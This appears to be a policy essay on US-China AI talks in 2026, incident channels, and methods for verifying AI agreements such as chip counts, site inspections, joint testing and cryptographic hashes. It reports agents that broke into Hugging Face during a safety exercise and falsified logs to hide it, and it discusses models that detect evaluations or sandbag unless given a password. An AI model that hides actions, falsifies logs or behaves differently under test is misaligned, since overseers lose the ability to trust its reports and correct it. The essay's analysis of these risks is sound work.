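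The remaining possibility is that the agencies aren't well coordinated. Within four months China founded an organisation to spread its AI, Xi praised openness, the planning ministry linked open source to compliance systems, a standards body began drafting its own rules for open models, and the commerce ministry proposed licences. Homeland Security Newswire concludes that Beijing is answering "not with one voice". But these steps can be consistent, since a government can both promote and regulate a product. The vague ranking threshold and the unexplained automatic licences may come from agencies that couldn't agree, or from officials who drafted quickly and were asking for comments.

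Control probably explains most of the draft, with leverage as an option that is easy to keep. The first refusals will be better evidence of the motive than the text. Refusing models because of what they can do would point to control, while basing approvals on the customer's country or the state of a trade dispute would point to leverage.

The draft works against its own aims by exempting whatever is already public, which gives a company with a very large model almost ready a reason to publish the weights before the final rule arrives. ChinaTalk noticed this incentive within days. Officials could have reduced it by requiring a licence for new releases above the thresholds during the consultation, though that would have alarmed the foreign users the ministry was trying to reassure. The incentive may not have mattered much. In the weeks after the announcement, Alibaba withheld its weights, and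 Tencent and Moonshot released models that were weaker at hacking, which suggests that large companies were already adjusting to what they thought the government wanted.

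## The US-China talks of 2026 and the problem of checking claims

In autumn 2026, while the US was secretly reviewing American models and China was drafting its export rules, the two governments agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. They put two modest commitments in writing. The evidence for a bigger promise, to keep humans involved in major military decisions, is a television interview with an American official. Neither government has explained how the other could check that promise.

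### What the governments wrote down

The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's official account of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology. But a few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

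Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first round of AI talks in New York on September 20, during trade talks. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue, and that the US proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

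Trump took a different position in public. On September 22 he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

On September 25 the White House published the results of the summit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was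 unclear what each side would tell the other.

China's foreign ministry described both commitments in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful with one government's account of what the other has accepted.

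### What officials said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a new agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing which truck to hit.

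VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" but does not mention armed forces. The meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen did produce a written declaration, but it dealt with nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

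On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

| Commitment | Where it comes from | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September summit | In both governments' written accounts |
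| Channel for AI incidents | September summit | In both governments' written accounts |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, November 10 | An American expectation |
| Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent's interview, November 20 | An American account of a conversation |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's press conference, November 20 | An intention |

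The dialogue's only confirmed meeting was in New York. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the second round would take place on November 27 and that officials were preparing it within the trade consultations. On November 24 Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news company Caixin, still described it as due that month. By early December there was no sign that it had happened.

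The Biden administration had a similar experience. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. Bessent's promise covers far more than the 2024 one, but it is weaker and has no agreed wording.

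Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, while the Treasury and China's trade negotiators lead the new ones. Bessent and He have the authority to make deals, but a dispute over chips or tariffs could easily interrupt the AI talks too.

### An incident report gives something away

Events in the summer of 2026 had shown why the two countries might need a channel for AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government could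 assure the other that such a breach was not an attack.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, was more demanding in its list of topics for November, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

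Each incident report would also reveal something about the AI involved. If an unreleased American model escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, a quick warning would let the company shut the model out, but it would also tell Beijing roughly what the model can do and perhaps which flaw it used. Washington could reveal less by naming the affected systems but not the model. If minor incidents also had to be reported, however, Beijing could learn a lot from the number and kind of warnings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments could accept that more easily, but they would not learn about near misses.

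### Why promises about AI are hard to check

Weapons inspectors have usually looked for objects, such as missile silos. AI is software, so a government could show inspectors one model and keep a better one elsewhere.

Test results depend on how hard the testers try, as the Kimi K3 tests showed, and on what the model does when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Today's models are much stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts,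 warned that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test can mislead its maker. A government could also train a model to do this deliberately. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) describes models trained to hide particular abilities unless the user typed a password. Without it, they did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge but normally on other tests. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. American investigators caught the company after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road, but inspectors cannot observe a rival's military AI in use.

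Promises about human control are even harder to check, because the same drone with the same software can wait for an officer's approval or attack without it. The only difference may be one setting, which an army could change in a crisis. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the Shenzhen understanding, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If approving a whole operation is enough, an army could comply with one signature at the start of a war. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

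### Enough to catch cheating, too little to help an enemy

Better inspections would solve some of these problems, but governments rarely accept them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states keep paying for arms races they could avoid by agreement because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A deal needs inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack, and often no such level of inspection exists. They find evidence for this in the great powers' arms rivalry before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

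The argument can be written as two inequalities. Suppose that cheating would gain a state G, and being caught would lose it L. If d is the chance that inspectors detect cheating, the state keeps its promise when

d × L ≥ G, or d ≥ G/L.

Suppose also that the agreement is worth V to the inspected state, and that it would lose H if an enemy learned its secrets. If e is the chance that inspections expose them, the state accepts inspections when

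e × H ≤ V, or e ≤ V/H.

A deal is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both. If G is 30, L is 50, V is 20 and H is 100, inspectors need at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, and the inspected state will tolerate at most a 20 percent chance of exposure. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of catching a violation and a 5 percent chance of exposing a secret, the results are as follows.

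| Visits | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |

Both sides would prefer a deal to an arms race, but they can't reach one because four visits are too few to deter cheating and five are more than the state will accept. Small changes can make a deal possible. If the inspectors' equipment reveals less, so that each visit has only a 3 percent chance of exposing a secret, the risk of exposure over five visits falls to 14 percent, which is low enough for the state to accept. If a state caught cheating loses 55 instead of 50, four visits are enough to deter it.

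AI looks like a hard case. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are most difficult when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from civilian ones and the technology is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely at many places, most of which hold secrets unrelated to the agreement. One data centre may train a chatbot, analyse satellite photographs and store a bank's records at the same time.

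### What each method can check

Researchers have proposed several ways around this. The methods check different claims, and none of them can prove that a state lacks a capability.

| Method | A limit on training | That a model has a capability | That a state lacks a capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips | For large training runs | No | No |
| Inspecting data centres | At declared sites | No | No |
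| Testing models | No | Yes | Weak evidence |
| Cryptographic commitments | Only with inspections | Only once someone tests the model | No |

Two studies from 2025 disagree somewhat about how close verification methods are to use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology, even assuming that states will try to cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer is security features inside the chips, two are monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers are hopeful about combining these layers but warn that much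 of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to break it.

With several layers of checks, no single one has to be very good. If a cheat has an even chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it gets past all three only one time in eight. The layers are not fully independent if the same government can both bribe the staff and tamper with the devices.

### Counting chips

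Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could use this in three steps:

1. Factories report the serial number of every advanced chip to a shared register.
2. Owners declare where each chip is, and inspectors visit a random sample.
3. Inspectors work out how much training any missing chips could do.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft rules, would then take 100,000 chips about a month, 10,000 chips about ten months and 1,000 chips about eight years. Inspectors can therefore tolerate losing track of 1,000 such chips, but not 100,000. Newer chips are several times faster, so the chip register also has to record each chip's type.

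Some of the technology for checking claims already exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai. An owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, though a thief who had extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

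Checking claims about AI chips requires their owner to reveal how many it has and where they are, which amounts to a list of targets. China has already objected to something less intrusive. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

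Counting chips will also get harder as China makes more of its own. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy as they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. American companies' sales records don't cover chips made in Chinese factories, so Washington would depend on Beijing's declarations for a growing share of the total.

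Even a perfect count would limit only training, not what a model can do or who runs a stolen copy.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they are doing. They could sit in the control room and read everything, but no government would allow that. The proposals therefore keep the secrets inside the building:

1. The data centre records each job its chips run, with a fingerprint of the inputs and results.
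2. Devices on the cables and power supply check that the chips are not doing unrecorded work.
3. Inspectors pick some of the recorded jobs at random.
4. A small computer that both sides trust, kept on the site, runs those jobs again and reports only whether the results match and the job was allowed.

Random checks are effective against large-scale cheating. If 1 percent of computing jobs break the rules, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent do, the chance falls to 26 percent. A big training run would therefore be hard to hide from random checks, but occasional misuse of a finished model could easily go undetected.

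Nuclear inspectors have tried something similar. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to check whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. They showed that it could work, but neither country used it on its weapons.

The tools for checking claims about AI are also at an early stage. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which a remote customer can check. This protects customers from a dishonest cloud company, but a treaty would need protection from a government that owns the building and has years to work on the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted keys from the secure areas of processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, they could also forge the assurances that Nvidia's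 system relies on.

The inspected side risks exposing its methods and its customers' data if the trusted computer leaks. It also has to let foreigners install devices in buildings that its armed forces may use. Site inspections can't reveal undeclared data centres, so they depend on the chip count.

### Testing models together

Testing is the most developed method of checking claims, at least between allies. British and American testers run evaluations together, as they did with Kimi K3. Bessent expected the dialogue with China to cover good practice for testing models before release, but by early December Washington and Beijing had not announced a joint test of any model.

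A test can prove that a capability is present, but it can't easily prove that one is absent, as with the weapons searches in Iraq. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a team that makes ten attempts has a 35 percent chance of seeing only failures, and needs 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent. If the owner has locked the ability behind a password, repeated attempts without the password won't reveal it.

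Tests also stop being useful once models can solve every task. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on the first attempt. Two models that both score 100 percent may still differ greatly in ability, so an agreement that bans models above a given score would need new tests every few months. Each side would then suspect the other of writing tests that favor its own models.

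Third parties could help by keeping the tests and models away from both governments. The September accord already calls for outside auditors at American companies. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that after a White House meeting on December 3, six companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies stressed the need for auditing standards, which suggests that the auditors will start without standards that everyone accepts. Beijing also has no reason to trust the auditors, because the American companies will be paying them.

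Testing a model shows the testers how capable it is, which the country that submitted it may want to hide. The test also shows that country what the testers know how to look for and any unrepaired flaws in their tasks.

### Proving something later: Anthropic's hashes

Cryptographic commitments let a government or company keep information secret and prove later that it had it. Anthropic used them in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and more than 99 percent of them were still unfixed, according to Digital Watch. Publishing the flaws would have helped attackers, but outsiders had no other way of knowing that Anthropic had found them. So Anthropic published hashes of its reports on some of the flaws and promised to release the details after they were fixed.

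A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a text of any length. With the widely used formula SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to an unknown text, or to find two texts with the same string. For a software flaw, the method works like this:

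1. The company writes a report that names the product, the faulty code and the attack, and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It computes the hash of the whole document and publishes only the hash.
3. It sends the report privately to the software's maker.
4. After the repair, it publishes the report and the random number. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one from months before.

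The random number prevents a rival from guessing what the document says. If the document contained only the name of one of 50,000 products, a rival could hash all 50,000 names in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

If the two hashes match, the company had that exact document by the day it published the first one. Until the company publishes the document, outsiders can't tell from the hash what it says. Even then, the hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, which others have to test, or that an AI found it, and it doesn't show what else the company knows. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers should ask about any hashes whose documents were never published.

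Governments could use the same method for secrets they expect to reveal later. For example, a hash of the December 2026 encryption findings would let the companies prove to Congress in a few years that they had the findings by a certain date, without revealing anything useful to Beijing. It would not rule out that they had the findings earlier.

Hashes can also support inspections. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a hash of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors its training record, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same hashes. A match would confirm that the declared run happened as described, but undeclared runs on other chips would leave no hashes to check.

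For the incident channel, hashes may be the most practical of these tools. Each government could send the other a daily hash of its laboratories' records of the instructions given to their agents. If an American agent then broke into a Chinese network, Washington could show Beijing that day's record, and Beijing could check it against the hash to confirm that it wasn't written after the event. The records would have to be kept where agents couldn't reach them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs. Beijing still couldn't rule out unrecorded instructions, but it would learn more than it could from a phone call.

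### Checking that a human decided

In 2013 two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a similar scheme for autonomous weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Armies would record the human decision behind each attack and protect the record with a hash, so that investigators could later check the record of a suspicious attack and know that nobody had altered it. No army is known to have accepted such a system. It would reveal little in peacetime, but investigators would learn a good deal about an army's tactics whenever it opened a record. The record would also show only that an officer pressed a button, even if that officer was approving two hundred targets an hour.

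The Shenzhen understanding may need little checking when the decision is whether to start a war. Neither Trump nor Xi has an obvious reason to leave that decision to software, so each would probably keep it whatever the other did. The temptation to break the understanding is greater in battle, where the side that waits for human approval may lose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wanted to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An unverified promise is weakest in battle because each army will suspect that the other has already stopped waiting for approval.

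### Whether more was available

In November, Washington and Beijing could have published one agreed sentence defining which operations count as major and what a human has to do. This would have revealed no secrets, and Biden had obtained something comparable on nuclear weapons. Without it, a future dispute will begin with an argument about what the leaders said.

It's hard to call the omission an institutional failure, though, because the two governments may not have been able to agree on such a sentence. Xi's general phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, and the Chinese side may have refused anything more specific. The White House had its own reasons to be vague. Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and an agreement with inspectors would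 look like that drift to the president's supporters. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Domestic politics favoured talking. Voters, many of whom objected to data centres, had just punished the Republicans in the midterm elections, and Trump was facing criticism over a series of technology outages. Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Announcing guardrails answered public worries without slowing any company, but giving details would have started arguments with the companies and within the cabinet.

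The stronger criticism is about preparation, because trusted computers, tamper-resistant devices and tests that both rivals accept take years to develop, and each side must be allowed to try to break them before it will trust them. The two governments could start this work without agreeing on any limits. If they wait until they want a treaty, they will have to either sign one that nobody can check or go without one.
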